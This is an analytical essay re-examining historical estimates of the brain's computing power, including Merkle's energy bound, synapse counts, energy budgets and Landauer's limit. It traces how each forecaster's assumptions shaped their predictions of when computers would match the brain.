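If the node is 2 micrometres long and has a surface of 30 square micrometres, the fibre is nearly 5 micrometres thick. Most of the brain's myelinated fibres are thinner, so the node is larger than most. This probably makes little difference, because thinner fibres have less membrane at each node but more nodes per millimetre.

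### The cost of recharging the membrane

The formula is a more definite mistake, since ½CV² is only half the energy needed to discharge and recharge a capacitor. A battery charging a capacitor delivers a charge of CV at the full voltage V, so it supplies CV² of energy. The capacitor stores half of this, and the other half turns into heat during charging. When the capacitor discharges, the stored half turns into heat too, so a full cycle uses CV².

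In a nerve fibre, the difference in sodium concentration between inside and outside acts as the battery. To raise the voltage from −60 to +50 millivolts, a charge of at least C × 0.11 must enter, where C is the capacitance, and the pumps must then push all of it back out against the full 0.11 volts. This takes CV², or 1.1 × 10^-14 joules, which halves Merkle's upper limit to about 9 × 10^14 jumps per second.

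Counting ions gives a still higher figure for the energy per jump. The charge amounts to about 620,000 sodium ions. The pump moves three of them for each molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, so a jump uses about 200,000 molecules. Each molecule releases about 10^-19 joules, for a total of 2 × 10^-14 joules per jump. Real impulses also let in more sodium than the theoretical minimum, though *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review of the brain's energy supply, puts the excess at only 25%. Including it raises the energy per jump to about five times Merkle's figure and lowers the ceiling to 4 × 10^14.

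Even this may be too generous. Ju, Hines and Yu (2016), in *Cable energy function of cortical axons*, calculated the energy directly from the electrical equations of a fibre and concluded that counting sodium ions underestimates it by 20–70%. Merkle had little evidence about myelinated fibres. More than twenty years later, Neishabouri and Faisal (2011), in *The metabolic efficiency of myelinated vs unmyelinated axons*, noted that nobody had directly estimated how much energy an impulse uses in a myelinated fibre. A fivefold error is within the tolerance Merkle claimed.

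### From jumps to synapses

To compare this ceiling with his synapse count, Merkle needed to know how many synapses an impulse reaches per millimetre. He couldn't find the figure in textbooks, so he estimated it from the speed of vision. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. A signal takes about a millisecond to cross a synapse, so it can cross at most 100 in that time. It travels roughly 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. That gives one synapse per millimetre, so he treated a one-millimetre jump as equivalent to a synapse operation.

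If that were right, the brain could perform at most 2 × 10^15 synaptic events per second. Merkle's estimate from counting synapses, 10^16 per second, is five times that limit. Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 is ten times the limit, and Bostrom's 5 × 10^16 (before he multiplied by five bits) is twenty-five times. Merkle described the energy figure as "only slightly smaller" than his synapse-based estimate and included both in his final range. But if the energy figure is an upper bound, the synapse-based estimate must be too high. The factor of five made little difference to his forecast that a desktop computer built with nanotechnology would one day perform 10^25 gate operations per second and equal a billion to a trillion people.

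The step from jumps to synapses doesn't work, however, because it counts only the synapses that a signal crosses as it passes from neuron to neuron. It leaves out the others that each impulse reaches through the branches of the axon. If a signal passes through a chain of 100 neurons with 10,000 synapses each, it crosses 100 synapses along the chain but causes a million synaptic events.

The relevant quantity is the spacing of synapses along a fibre and its branches, which anatomists have measured. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, gives the average neuron in the human cortex 17,500 synapses on 100 millimetres of axon, or 175 per millimetre. Studies of single neurons in animals count boutons, the small swellings where an axon forms its synapses. In the rat, *Morphological Characteristics of Electrophysiologically Characterized Layer Vb Pyramidal Cells* reports 20 to 22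 boutons per 100 micrometres in a deep layer of the cortex. Nearer the surface, *A gradual depth-dependent change in connectivity features of supragranular pyramidal cells* reports 16.5 to 18.5 per 100 micrometres, with about 1,900 to 2,000 boutons on 11 millimetres of axon in a typical cell. The widest spacing of these measurements is in the cat's visual cortex, where *A biological blueprint for the axons of superficial layer pyramidal cells* gives average gaps of 17 to 20 micrometres within clusters of boutons and 28 micrometres on the stretches between clusters.

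The table applies these spacings to Merkle's 2 × 10^15 millimetres per second, treating each bouton as one synapse.

| Fibres | Synapses per millimetre | Ceiling, synaptic events per second |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle's assumption | 1 | 2 × 10^15 |
| Cat visual cortex, linking stretches | 35 | 7 × 10^16 |
| Cat visual cortex, clusters | 51 to 58 | 10^17 |
| Rat cortex, upper layers | 165 to 185 | 3.3 to 3.7 × 10^17 |
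| Human cortex, average | 175 | 3.5 × 10^17 |
| Rat cortex, deep layer | 204 to 224 | 4.1 to 4.5 × 10^17 |

Even the smallest measured spacing raises the upper limit above Bostrom's figure, so the limit would no longer rule out any of the three synapse counts.

But this correction combines the closely spaced synapses of one kind of fibre with the low cost of another. Most of the cortex's synapses sit on thin branches without myelin, where the impulse has to recharge the entire surface instead of jumping. By Lennie's figures, an impulse uses about 8 × 10^8 molecules of ATP to travel through 100 millimetres of such branches. That is 8 × 10^-13 joules per millimetre, about 160 times Merkle's figure for a jump. Ten watts then pays for 1.25 × 10^13 millimetres per second, and at 175 synapses per millimetre the ceiling is

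1.25 × 10^13 × 175 ≈ 2 × 10^15 synaptic events per second,

which is Merkle's original answer. He had underestimated the number of synapses per millimetre and the cost per millimetre by nearly the same factor. I.e. the number survives, but only by luck, since nothing in his reasoning linked the two.

Merkle also left out the energy used at the synapse itself. According to Lennie, the currents that an impulse sets off in the receiving neurons account for 52% of the energy it uses, and conduction along the axon for only 33%. Most of the rest goes to the dendrites and to releasing and recycling the chemical messenger. Dividing Lennie's total of 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP per impulse among 17,500 synapses gives about 140,000 molecules, or 1.4 × 10^-14 joules, per synaptic event. At that rate, ten watts would power 7 × 10^14 events per second.

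At that energy per synaptic operation, Merkle's synapse count would require about 140 watts, Kurzweil's about 270 and Bostrom's nearly 700. The corrected bound therefore excludes all three more firmly than Merkle's original did. Sarpeshkar's count of a few times 10^15 is also above the corrected bound. The bound doesn't apply to the update rate in the note to Bostrom's calculation, because that rate describes a program, not tissue.

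*Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the energy use of the primate cortex by its number of synapses and gets 160,000 to 280,000 molecules of ATP per synapse per second. If each impulse uses 140,000 molecules at a synapse, that is enough for an average of only one or two impulses per second, even if the cortex used all its energy for signalling, whereas Merkle had assumed ten.

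The other calculation comes from Karlheinz Meier, a physicist who worked on brain-like hardware. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) reports hearing it at a seminar. Meier assumed that an impulse uses 10^-10 joules and each transmission at a synapse uses 10^-14. With 10^11 neurons firing once a second and 10^15 synapses each receiving one signal a second, the impulses use 10 watts and the synapses another 10, for a total equal to the brain's 20 watts. The match is a little too exact, because it leaves no energy for anything else the brain does.

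### How the brain divides its energy

Merkle guessed that 10 of the brain's 25 watts go to useful computation, and later research has examined this input more closely than his others. David Attwell and Simon Laughlin published the first detailed energy budget in 2001, for the rat cortex. According to the review article *Synapses*, they assumed that neurons fire four times a second and assigned 47% of the energy to impulses and 34% to the currents in receiving neurons. Another 13% went to maintaining resting voltages, and the remaining 6% went to recycling the chemical messenger and to the calcium that triggers its release.

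Attwell and Laughlin had based their estimate of the energy an impulse uses on the giant axon of the squid, where sodium and potassium channels are open together for part of the impulse. The two flows partly cancel, so far more sodium has to enter than if the channels opened separately. In mammals, the channels overlap much less. By 2012, Howarth and colleagues had lowered the estimate for a rodent neuron to about 1.2 × 10^8 molecules of ATP per impulse, according to *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*. That is about a third of the rodent figure that Lennie had scaled up for human neurons.

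A second correction raised the estimate of how much energy synapses use. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* attributes the low early figures to an assumption that synapses release their chemical less often than they do. Researchers may also still underestimate the energy needed to recycle the small packets that hold the chemical. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* points out that this recycling quickly breaks down when experimenters block the production of ATP.

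| Budget | Impulses | Synapses | Resting voltages | Housekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attwell and Laughlin, 2001 (rat cortex) | 47% | 40% | 13% | Left out |
| Lennie, 2003 (human cortex) | 5% | 8% | 38% | 49% |
| Howarth and colleagues, 2012 (cortex) | 16% | 44% | 15% | 25% |

Housekeeping means the work of any living cell, such as making proteins and fats. Lennie's shares for impulses and synapses are small because together they make up only the 13% left after the other uses of energy. Estimates of the synapses' share still vary a lot. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors* puts it at 80% of the brain's energy, nearly twice Howarth and colleagues' figure for the cortex.

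These revisions change the ceiling only modestly. If the energy needed to send the impulse falls to a third and everything else in Lennie's calculation stays the same, a synaptic event uses about 100,000 molecules of ATP instead of 140,000. Ten watts would then power 10^15 events per second. More frequent neurotransmitter release at synapses would raise the energy used per event again.

The budgets count more strongly against the idea that the brain could get near Merkle's original limit of 2 × 10^15 jumps. To reach it, the brain would have to spend all 10 watts on impulses in myelinated fibres. These fibres run mainly through the white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, and *Axonal energy metabolism, and the effects in aging and neurodegenerative diseases* estimates that impulses use less than 1% of the white matter's energy.

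Another way to divide the budget is to separate computing from sending the results elsewhere. Levy and Calvert (2021) did this for the cortex in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. A preprint of the study, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts the cortex's computation at 0.1 watts and its long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. The ratio depends on what one counts as computation and what as communication. The first version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at a little over 20 times as much.

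Either version supports Merkle's opening premise that moving signals is a major limit on what a brain can do. His figure of 10 watts also looks reasonable. The cortex uses 44% of the brain's energy, so if the rest of the brain divides its energy as the cortex does, computation and communication together take about 8 watts.

But if nearly all of the brain's power is used for communication, dividing it by the energy of an impulse limits only how many messages the brain can send. The result is very weak evidence of how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce what a neuron does with those messages. A neuron that did the equivalent of a thousand operations on each incoming impulse might use hardly any more energy than one that did a single addition.

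Computers also use far more energy to move data than to compute with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 2 × 10^-14 joules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 × 10^-9 joules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. The addition alone uses about as much energy as a synaptic event.

### Landauer's limit

Merkle's bound depends on how nerve fibres happen to work. A more general bound comes from physics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information has a minimum energy cost of

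kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. Before the erasure, the device could be in either of two states. Afterwards it is in one particular state whatever it held before. The number of possible arrangements inside the device has halved, and the second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total to fall, so the device must release enough heat to make up for it in its surroundings.

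At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. Carlsmith divides the brain's 20 watts by this and gets at most 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. He also quotes Sandberg's figure of 1.6 × 10^22, which is more than twice as high because Sandberg used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. That value is correct at about 136 kelvin (−137 °C), far below body temperature.

Landauer's bound is about 3.5 million times looser than Merkle's. A factor of two comes from using 20 watts instead of 10, and the rest comes from the energy assumed for the basic step. In Merkle's jump, about 620,000 sodium ions cross the membrane, and the pumps use roughly 4kT to move each one back, about six times the minimum for erasing a bit. Together, the ions carry one piece of information, that an impulse has passed. The fibre needs so many because it has to change the voltage of a whole millimetre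 of membrane, whose capacitance determines the charge required.

The table gives the maximum rate for several possible steps if the brain spent all 20 watts on that step alone.

| Basic step | Energy, joules | Maximum per second at 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at body temperature | 3 × 10^-21 | 7 × 10^21 |
| Using one molecule of ATP | 10^-19 | 2 × 10^20 |
| One jump between nodes (Merkle) | 5 × 10^-15 | 4 × 10^15 |
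| One synaptic event, all costs included | 1.4 × 10^-14 | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| One impulse of a cortical neuron, all costs included | 2.4 × 10^-10 | 8 × 10^10 |

The highest and lowest limits differ by a factor of nearly 10^11, entirely because of the choice of step. The limits for large steps are much more informative, but each depends on the assumption that the brain does nothing useful in smaller steps.

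### Whether Landauer's limit constrains the brain

If the brain did ordinary computer arithmetic, the limit on erasures would also limit its FLOP/s. Adding two 8-bit numbers and keeping only the 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, so 7 × 10^21 erasures per second allow at most 9 × 10^20 such additions per second. Multiplication erases more, because the circuit discards intermediate results. Carlsmith cites an estimate of 512 erasures for an 8-bit multiplication in the most efficient digital design, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 per second.

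None of the main estimates from the 1990s comes close to the limit. Even Bostrom's 10^17 operations per second, at 8 erasures per operation, would use only about a nine-thousandth of the erasures the limit allows. The limit matters for the largest later figures. At the same 8 erasures per operation, Dettmers's 10^21 FLOP/s would take 8 × 10^21 erasures per second, slightly too many. The network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a cortical neuron would take 1.6 × 10^22 per second if scaled up to the whole brain.

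This doesn't refute either of them, because the brain may get the same results without erasing as much. Some hard problems can in principle be solved without erasing anything. For example, the product of two primes has only one pair of prime factors, so factoring it loses no information, even though it can take a computer an enormous number of operations. Carlsmith concludes that the step from erasures to FLOP/s needs a separate argument.

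Physicists disagree about how far a computer can avoid erasing information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so no step has to erase anything. Jess Riedel and Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that converting an ordinary program to this form adds only modest amounts of time and memory. David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020) that a machine used more than once must clear its stored information before the next task, which cancels the savings.

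Wolpert accepted 20 watts divided by kT ln 2 as a rough first upper bound on the brain's erasures, though he said a rigorous version would be a large research project. Landauer's formula applies to a simple device at a single temperature, whereas the brain constantly takes in new information and runs many computations at once. He also expected the bound to be far too high, since a neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. Cells can come much closer to the limit in protein synthesis, whose efficiency Wolpert put within about a factor of a hundred of it.

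Sandberg roughly estimated how much information the brain actually erases. In one simple mathematical model of a neural network, each neuron erases about one bit per impulse. If 10^11 neurons each fire once a second, they erase 10^11 bits per second, which at Landauer's limit would take less than a billionth of a watt. By this estimate, the brain uses almost 10^11 times the minimum power.

Most of the experts Carlsmith asked thought that matching the brain probably takes fewer FLOPs per second than the 7 × 10^21 bits the brain could erase in that time. Riedel argued that perception discards a huge amount of information. To dodge a rock, for example, the brain has to reduce the information from trillions of photons to a choice between left and right. Jared Kaplan, another physicist, expected about one erasure for each basic operation in any computing system, and doubted that something as big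 and warm as a brain could compute reversibly. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, was less sure, and thought some processes in the brain might be close to reversible.

Christiano offered a tighter limit that doesn't use Landauer's principle. He was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP to do as much useful work as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules per second, so matching it would take at most about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds arguments like this one, based on how wasteful the brain's parts are, more persuasive than the limit from Landauer's principle. He considers it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but admits that this isn't a strict physical bound.

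People also dispute whether the brain is already about as efficient as a computer can be. In *Brain Efficiency*, a long online essay, Jacob Cannell argues that it is fairly close, because practical computers also need energy for wiring and for reliable signals. He estimated that an analog operation equivalent to an 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts, or 10^-15 joules. A reply titled *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that the laws of physics require less than 0.32 electronvolts for the same multiplication done digitally, and set no minimum energy for moving a bit. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which can't recover the energy they put into a signal, and agreed that he should say so more consistently.

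By Lennie's figures, a synaptic event uses about 85,000 electronvolts, which is 14 times Cannell's practical minimum and more than 250,000 times the minimum in the reply. The objection about moving bits also applies to Merkle's bound. He limited his claim about the energy needed to carry an impulse to "the electrochemical technology of the brain", and a computer with better wiring wouldn't have to use as much.

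## Which assumptions produced the spread

The forecasters' totals for the whole brain ranged from about 10^12 to 2.5 × 10^17 per second. They differ partly because the authors assumed different numbers of neurons. Dividing each total by its author's neuron count removes that part of the difference and gives the processing rate his estimate implies for a single neuron.

### Operations per neuron

The table below divides most of the estimates by 10^11 neurons. It divides the retina estimates by 10^8 nerve cells, the count Moravec and Merkle both gave, and Freitas's estimate by 10^10, his own count for the brain. Sarpeshkar's total covers only the cortex, so the table divides it by the cortex's roughly 19 billion neurons. The last column divides by synapses instead, using each author's own count for the brain and Sarpeshkar's count of a billion for the retina.

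| Estimate | What the author counted | Per neuron, per second | Per synapse, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, retina | Instructions | 10 | 1 |
| Merkle, retina | Analog additions | 100 | 10 |
| Moravec, brain, 1988 | Instructions | 100 | 0.1 |
| Freitas, after dividing by 64 | 64-bit numbers | 160 | 0.16 |
| Moravec, brain, 1998 | Instructions | 1,000 | 1 |
| Freitas, before dividing by 64 | Bits | 10^4 | 10 |
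| Merkle, energy | Impulses travelling one millimetre | 2 × 10^4 | 2 |
| Merkle and Mead, synapse counts | Synaptic events | 10^5 | 10 |
| Sarpeshkar, cortex | Synaptic events | 10^5 to 2 × 10^5 | 7.5 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Calculations | 2 × 10^5 | 200 |
| Bostrom, before rounding | Bits | 2.5 × 10^6 | 500 |

Bostrom assigned each neuron 250,000 times as much processing as Moravec assigned each neuron in the retina. Of these two figures, only Moravec's is based on a comparison with working software. Moravec scaled from the retina to the whole brain by volume, which raised his figure from 10 instructions per neuron to 1,000. In his retinal method, Merkle scaled by the number of cells instead, so every neuron in the brain gets 100 additions per second, however many neurons there are.

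Moravec doubted that 1,000 instructions per second could simulate a real neuron, which can send up to 1,000 precisely timed impulses per second. He had in mind programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons. Each group would get a million instructions per second, less than half of what Bostrom allowed for one neuron.

The last column helps explain a gap between two of Merkle's results. His retinal method gives 100 operations per neuron, while his synapse count gives 100,000. Merkle attributed the gap to the units. He wasn't surprised that the brain could do fewer analog additions than synapse operations, because analog additions "seem intuitively more powerful". But a synapse that adds its weight to a cell's voltage is performing an analog addition, so the difference in units seems unlikely to account for a factor of a thousand.

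Measured per synapse, the gap disappears, because both results come to 10 per second. Sarpeshkar's retinal neurons have about 10 synapses each and Merkle's brain neurons have 10,000. If Merkle had scaled up from the retina by synapses, he would have reached 10^16, the same as his synapse count. (This relies on Sarpeshkar's uncertain figure for the retina.)

### How much each assumption contributed

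Freitas and Bostrom used the same formula and ended up further apart than any other pair of forecasters. Freitas's final figure was about 1.6 × 10^12 before rounding, and Bostrom's was 2.5 × 10^17, or 160,000 times as much. Five choices account for all of it. Bostrom assumed ten times as many neurons, five times as many synapses on each, ten times the firing rate and five times as many bits per signal, and he didn't divide by 64:

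10 × 5 × 10 × 5 × 64 = 160,000.

The largest of these factors is the 64, which has nothing to do with the brain.

Estimates that nearly agree can rest on assumptions that differ just as much. Kurzweil's total is only twice Merkle's, but he assumed a tenth as many synapses and twenty times the firing rate. If they had swapped firing rates, Merkle's total would have been 2 × 10^17 and Kurzweil's 10^15.

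The table ranks the assumptions by how far apart the forecasters were on each. It leaves out Leitl, who wanted to copy a particular person's brain and made his estimate for that purpose.

| Assumption | Values the forecasters used | Largest divided by smallest | Values in later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling factor from retina to brain | 1,000 to 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Operations per bit | 1/64 or 1 | 64 | No fixed rate |
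| Average firing rate | 10 to 200 Hz | 20 | 0.1 to 2 Hz |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Neurons in the brain | 10^10 to 10^11 | 10 | 8.6 × 10^10 |
| Operations or bits per synaptic event | 1 to 5 | 5 | 1 to 100, possibly far more |

The value of 1,000 for the scaling factor comes from the middle of Merkle's range, and 100,000 is Moravec's volume ratio.

This ranking shows where the forecasters disagreed, but it is a poor guide to where they could have been wrong. Almost all of them counted one operation per synaptic event, and that is now the most uncertain number in the formula. Carlsmith allows anything from 1 to 100, and the artificial network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a cortical neuron needs millions. The spread in the published totals therefore understates the uncertainty, because a value that forecasters copy from one another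 adds nothing to the spread.

The firing rates the forecasters assumed differ by a factor of 20, but all of them are too high, by a factor of 10 to 200 if the true average is 1 Hz. Merkle cited a textbook for his value, but the others may have come from general reading. According to AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans*, popular articles and websites commonly give rates anywhere from below 1 to 200 Hz, without references.

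### Recalculating Bostrom's estimate

Bostrom's inputs are the easiest to update, because he listed them all:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 Hz × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17 per second.

The firing rate needs the biggest change. AI Impacts regards 100 Hz as a high upper limit for the average, because a normal neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times a second and around 90% of neurons rarely fire. Its own rough calculation extends Lennie's energy-based figure of 0.16 Hz from the cortex to the whole brain. The cortex has about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy, so the brain as a whole should be somewhat more active:

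0.16 × 0.80 ÷ 0.44 = 0.29 Hz.

A rate of 1 Hz is therefore on the generous side. Using it lowers Bostrom's total to 2.5 × 10^15. Since a computer can add a five-bit number in one step, replacing the five bits with one operation gives

10^11 × 5,000 × 1 × 1 = 5 × 10^14 operations per second.

This is five times Moravec's 10^14. Before the changes, it was 2,500 times.

The same two changes, a shared firing rate and one operation per event, also bring the other estimates based on synapse counts closer together. Kurzweil's inputs then give 10^14, the same as Moravec's figure, while Merkle's give 10^15 and Freitas's 10^13. The remaining differences among the synapse-based estimates come only from the number of synapses used.

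Bostrom attributed the gap between his estimate and Moravec's to redundancy among neurons. Correcting the firing rate and the unit removes a factor of 500, which leaves a factor of at most five for redundancy to explain. The brain may well be redundant, but the gap is not evidence of it. Bostrom did suspect that his inputs were too high, and wrote that the true value "might be much lower".

### Evidence or coincidence

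The two estimates are within a factor of five and appear to confirm each other, especially since they start from such different data. Moravec used robot vision programs and the number of fibres in the optic nerve, while the recalculation uses counts of neurons and synapses and the brain's energy supply. Moravec also couldn't have adjusted his figure to fit, because Lennie did not publish the energy calculation until 2003.

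But Moravec's result depends on the scaling factor, and any factor between 1,000 and 1,000,000 is defensible. These factors produce totals from 10^12 to 10^15. Totals between 10^14 and 10^15, one of the three orders of magnitude in that range, are within a factor of five of 5 × 10^14. A scaling factor picked at random, with each order of magnitude equally likely, would therefore have had about one chance in three of agreeing this well.

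Moravec's 1998 paper doesn't narrow the choice. He scaled up from the retina to the brain by volume in a single sentence, and didn't mention the neuron ratio that had made him compromise ten years earlier. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson wrote that the article made him consider becoming much more hopeful about AI timescales. He thought its major flaw was that Moravec hadn't tried to anticipate and answer objections.

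The agreement also depends on which other errors are corrected. With a retina of realistic size, scaling by volume gives 8.5 × 10^12 instructions per second, about one-sixtieth of the recalculated figure. If the retina also needs 2 × 10^11 operations per second, as a simple model with one unit per cell would suggest, the total rises to 1.7 × 10^15, about three times the recalculated figure.

An exact match requires a scaling factor of 500,000, which is the ratio of Bostrom's synapses to Sarpeshkar's retinal synapses. Moravec's retina does one instruction per synapse per second, so scaling it up by synapses means multiplying Bostrom's 5 × 10^14 synapses by one per second. The recalculation does the same multiplication. The results match only because one instruction per synapse per second in the retina equals one impulse per synapse per second in the brain, and there is no obvious reason why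 those two numbers should be equal.

The recalculated figure has plenty of freedom too:

| Change to the recalculation | Operations per second | Compared with Moravec's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10^14 | 5 times |
| Average rate of 0.1 Hz | 5 × 10^13 | Half |
| Adding a simple neuron model, updated every millisecond | 1.8 × 10^15 | 18 times |
| 100 operations per synaptic event | 5 × 10^16 | 500 times |
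| Updating every synapse every 10 milliseconds | 5 × 10^16 | 500 times |

The simple neuron model is Izhikevich's, which requires 13,000 FLOPs per neuron per second. The last row follows the note where Bostrom treated his 100 Hz as the program's time step. If the number is a time step, measured firing rates don't affect it, and the two estimates never converge.

So the close match is mostly luck. In 1998 the two best-known estimates differed by a factor of 1,000, apparently because of a disagreement over how the brain computes. The recalculation shows only that a factor of 100 came from one wrong input, the firing rate.

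### Measurements and definitions

Some of the disagreements were about facts. Freitas thought the brain had 10^10 neurons and Bostrom thought it had 10^11. Azevedo and colleagues counted them and found that Bostrom was nearly right. Better microscopes and electrodes could settle similar disagreements about synapses and firing rates. Still, Carlsmith was surprised by how uncertain many basic facts about the brain are, and by how wrong some widely repeated numbers had been. Textbook writers long claimed, for example, that the brain has ten supporting cells, called glia, for every neuron, when the true ratio is about one to one.

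The number of synapses per neuron and the firing rate also limit each other. Every impulse uses energy at every synapse it reaches, so a brain with more synapses per neuron can sustain fewer impulses on the same energy supply. Carlsmith suggests that 10,000 synapses per neuron may be incompatible with the higher firing rates for this reason. A forecaster who multiplies the top of one range by the top of the other may be describing a brain that needs more energy than it gets.

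Bostrom's and Freitas's estimates differ by a factor of 160,000, the largest disagreement in the literature. Their figures for neurons, synapses and firing rates contribute a factor of 500. The remaining factor of 320, almost half the gap on a logarithmic scale, comes from the bits per signal and Freitas's division by 64, which depend on what each of them counts as an operation. Bostrom's method implies that 10^14 bits per second equal 10^14 operations per second, while Freitas's gives 1.6 × 10^12. No experiment could settle which is right, because the two methods would give different totals even for identical brains.

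The retinal scaling factor is harder to classify because it depends on both measurement and judgment. Anatomists can measure the ratio of volumes, neurons or synapses precisely, but they can't measure which ratio tracks the amount of computing, and that choice changes the answer a thousandfold. Comparing programs with other parts of the brain would help in principle, but the estimates from hearing and image recognition range from below 10^12 to 3 × 10^17, which rules out very little. The number of operations per synaptic event also depends on both measurement and judgment. Researchers can find out by experiment what a dendrite does with its inputs, but they still have to decide how much of that a computer must reproduce.

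### From a factor of 10,000 to twenty years

Leaving aside Freitas's final figure, the main results range from 10^13 to 10^17, a factor of 10^4, or a little over 13 doublings. If computers double in speed every 12 months, they reach the highest estimate about 13 years after the lowest. If they double every 18 months, the gap is about 20 years.

The general formula for the wait is

years = T × log₂(C ÷ S),

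where T is the doubling time in years, C is the speed required and S is the speed of today's best computer. The table applies it to Bostrom's starting point of 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, counting from the beginning of 1998.

| Brain, operations per second | Doublings needed | Date, doubling every 12 months | Date, doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Moravec, 1988) | 2.7 | 2000 | 2002 |
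| 10^14 (Moravec, 1998) | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 |
| 5 × 10^14 (Bostrom, recalculated) | 8.4 | 2006 | 2010 |
| 10^16 (Merkle's synapse count) | 12.7 | 2010 | 2017 |
| 10^17 (Bostrom, as published) | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 (Bostrom, before rounding) | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 |

Bostrom gave dates of 2004 to 2008 for the lower figure and 2015 to 2024 for the upper one. The upper dates are a year or two later than 10^17 implies, but they fit 2.5 × 10^17 exactly. He may have calculated with the full product and rounded it only in print, or he may have rounded his dates up, as he seems to have done with 2008.

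If he had assumed a firing rate of 1 Hz and one operation per event, his upper dates would have been 2006 to 2010. These two changes would have cut his estimate for the brain by a factor of 500 but made the forecast only 9 to 14 years earlier.

Forecasters tolerated such large errors because the wait depends on the logarithm of C. Multiplying C by ten adds 3.3 doublings to the wait, whether the original estimate was 10^13 or 10^17. If growth had been linear, the same errors would have made the forecasts useless. A best supercomputer that gained 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second every year would have reached 10^14 after about 66 years and 10^17 after about 67,000 years.

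Readers at the time shared this relaxed attitude. Thomas Donaldson, a contributor to a cryonics mailing list, wrote that a close look at Merkle's figures might give him reasons to doubt the estimate by as much as a factor of ten, but that this was "trivia". He was much more interested in what the estimate was supposed to signify. Merkle replied to him in a newsgroup post, *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits* (1989).

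An error in the doubling time, T, matters more because T multiplies the whole wait. Lengthening T from 12 to 18 months delays reaching 10^14 by three years and 10^17 by eight. At one doubling a year, the estimate of the brain's processing power would have to be off by a factor of 256 to cause the same eight-year delay. By Moravec's account, the time computers took to double in capacity fell from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. At the post-war pace, the factor of 10^4 would have taken 27 years to cover.

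The spread looks much bigger in money than in years. Moravec wanted to know when 10^14 instructions per second would cost $1,000. If matching the brain takes 10^4 times as much computing power, it would cost about $10 million in that year. That is the price of a supercomputer and, by Moravec's own argument, too much to spend on imitating one person.

A large error in the estimate is also tolerable only while computing power keeps doubling. Bostrom trusted Moore's law for about fifteen years, enough time for 10 doublings at 18 months each or 15 at 12 months. That would take the best supercomputer to between 1.5 × 10^15 and 5 × 10^16 operations per second. At either pace, the extrapolation would reach Moravec's estimate even if it were too low by a factor of ten, but would fall short of Bostrom's own upper estimate.

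## Imitating the brain's parts or matching its performance

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 is lower than Bostrom's 10^17 partly because the two wanted different things from a computer. Moravec wanted programs that do the brain's work efficiently, by whatever means. He acknowledged in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998) that his 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron would be enough only for programs that imitate about a thousand neurons at a time. Bostrom described 10^17 as the computing power needed to simulate every neuron individually.

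The forecasters had chosen different levels of detail. This level is the smallest part of the brain that the computer imitates separately, such as a molecule, a synapse, a neuron or a group of neurons. Suppose a thousand noisy neurons all signal the same quantity, such as the speed of a moving object. If each has 5,000 synapses that receive one impulse per second, a program that adds up the impulses one by one performs five million additions per second. A program that stores the speed as a single number and updates it 100 times a second, with 100 instructions for each update, needs only 10,000 instructions per second. The second program needs 500 times fewer operations, but nobody can write it without knowing what the thousand neurons are for.

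### Cheaper hardware, harder software

Moravec discussed this trade-off in *Ripples and Puddles*, an essay that Moravec's *Supplemental commentary for ROBOT* dates to April 2000. He put his own level of detail at the edge detector, where a few hundred thousand calculations per second do the job of a few hundred neurons. (In his retina calculation, an edge detector needs far less, about 1,000 instructions per second for 100 neurons. The larger figure matches his average for the whole brain.)

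Representing each neuron separately would take more computing, "maybe a lot", and would rule out shortcuts that replace many neurons at once. But nobody would have to invent any efficient algorithms. A programmer with good models of neurons and a wiring diagram of a brain could copy the network and run it.

Programs that imitate the brain at a level coarser than edge detectors need less computing power but are harder to find. Moravec allowed that a very abstract program might think like a person on the computers of 2000, as traditional AI researchers hoped. But finding it might take geniuses several lifetimes, and even the most efficient program might be too big for a PC. He expected the middle level, building up from perception, to succeed first, because animals had evolved that way. He also expected simulations of entire animal nervous systems within decades, but not soon enough to be first.

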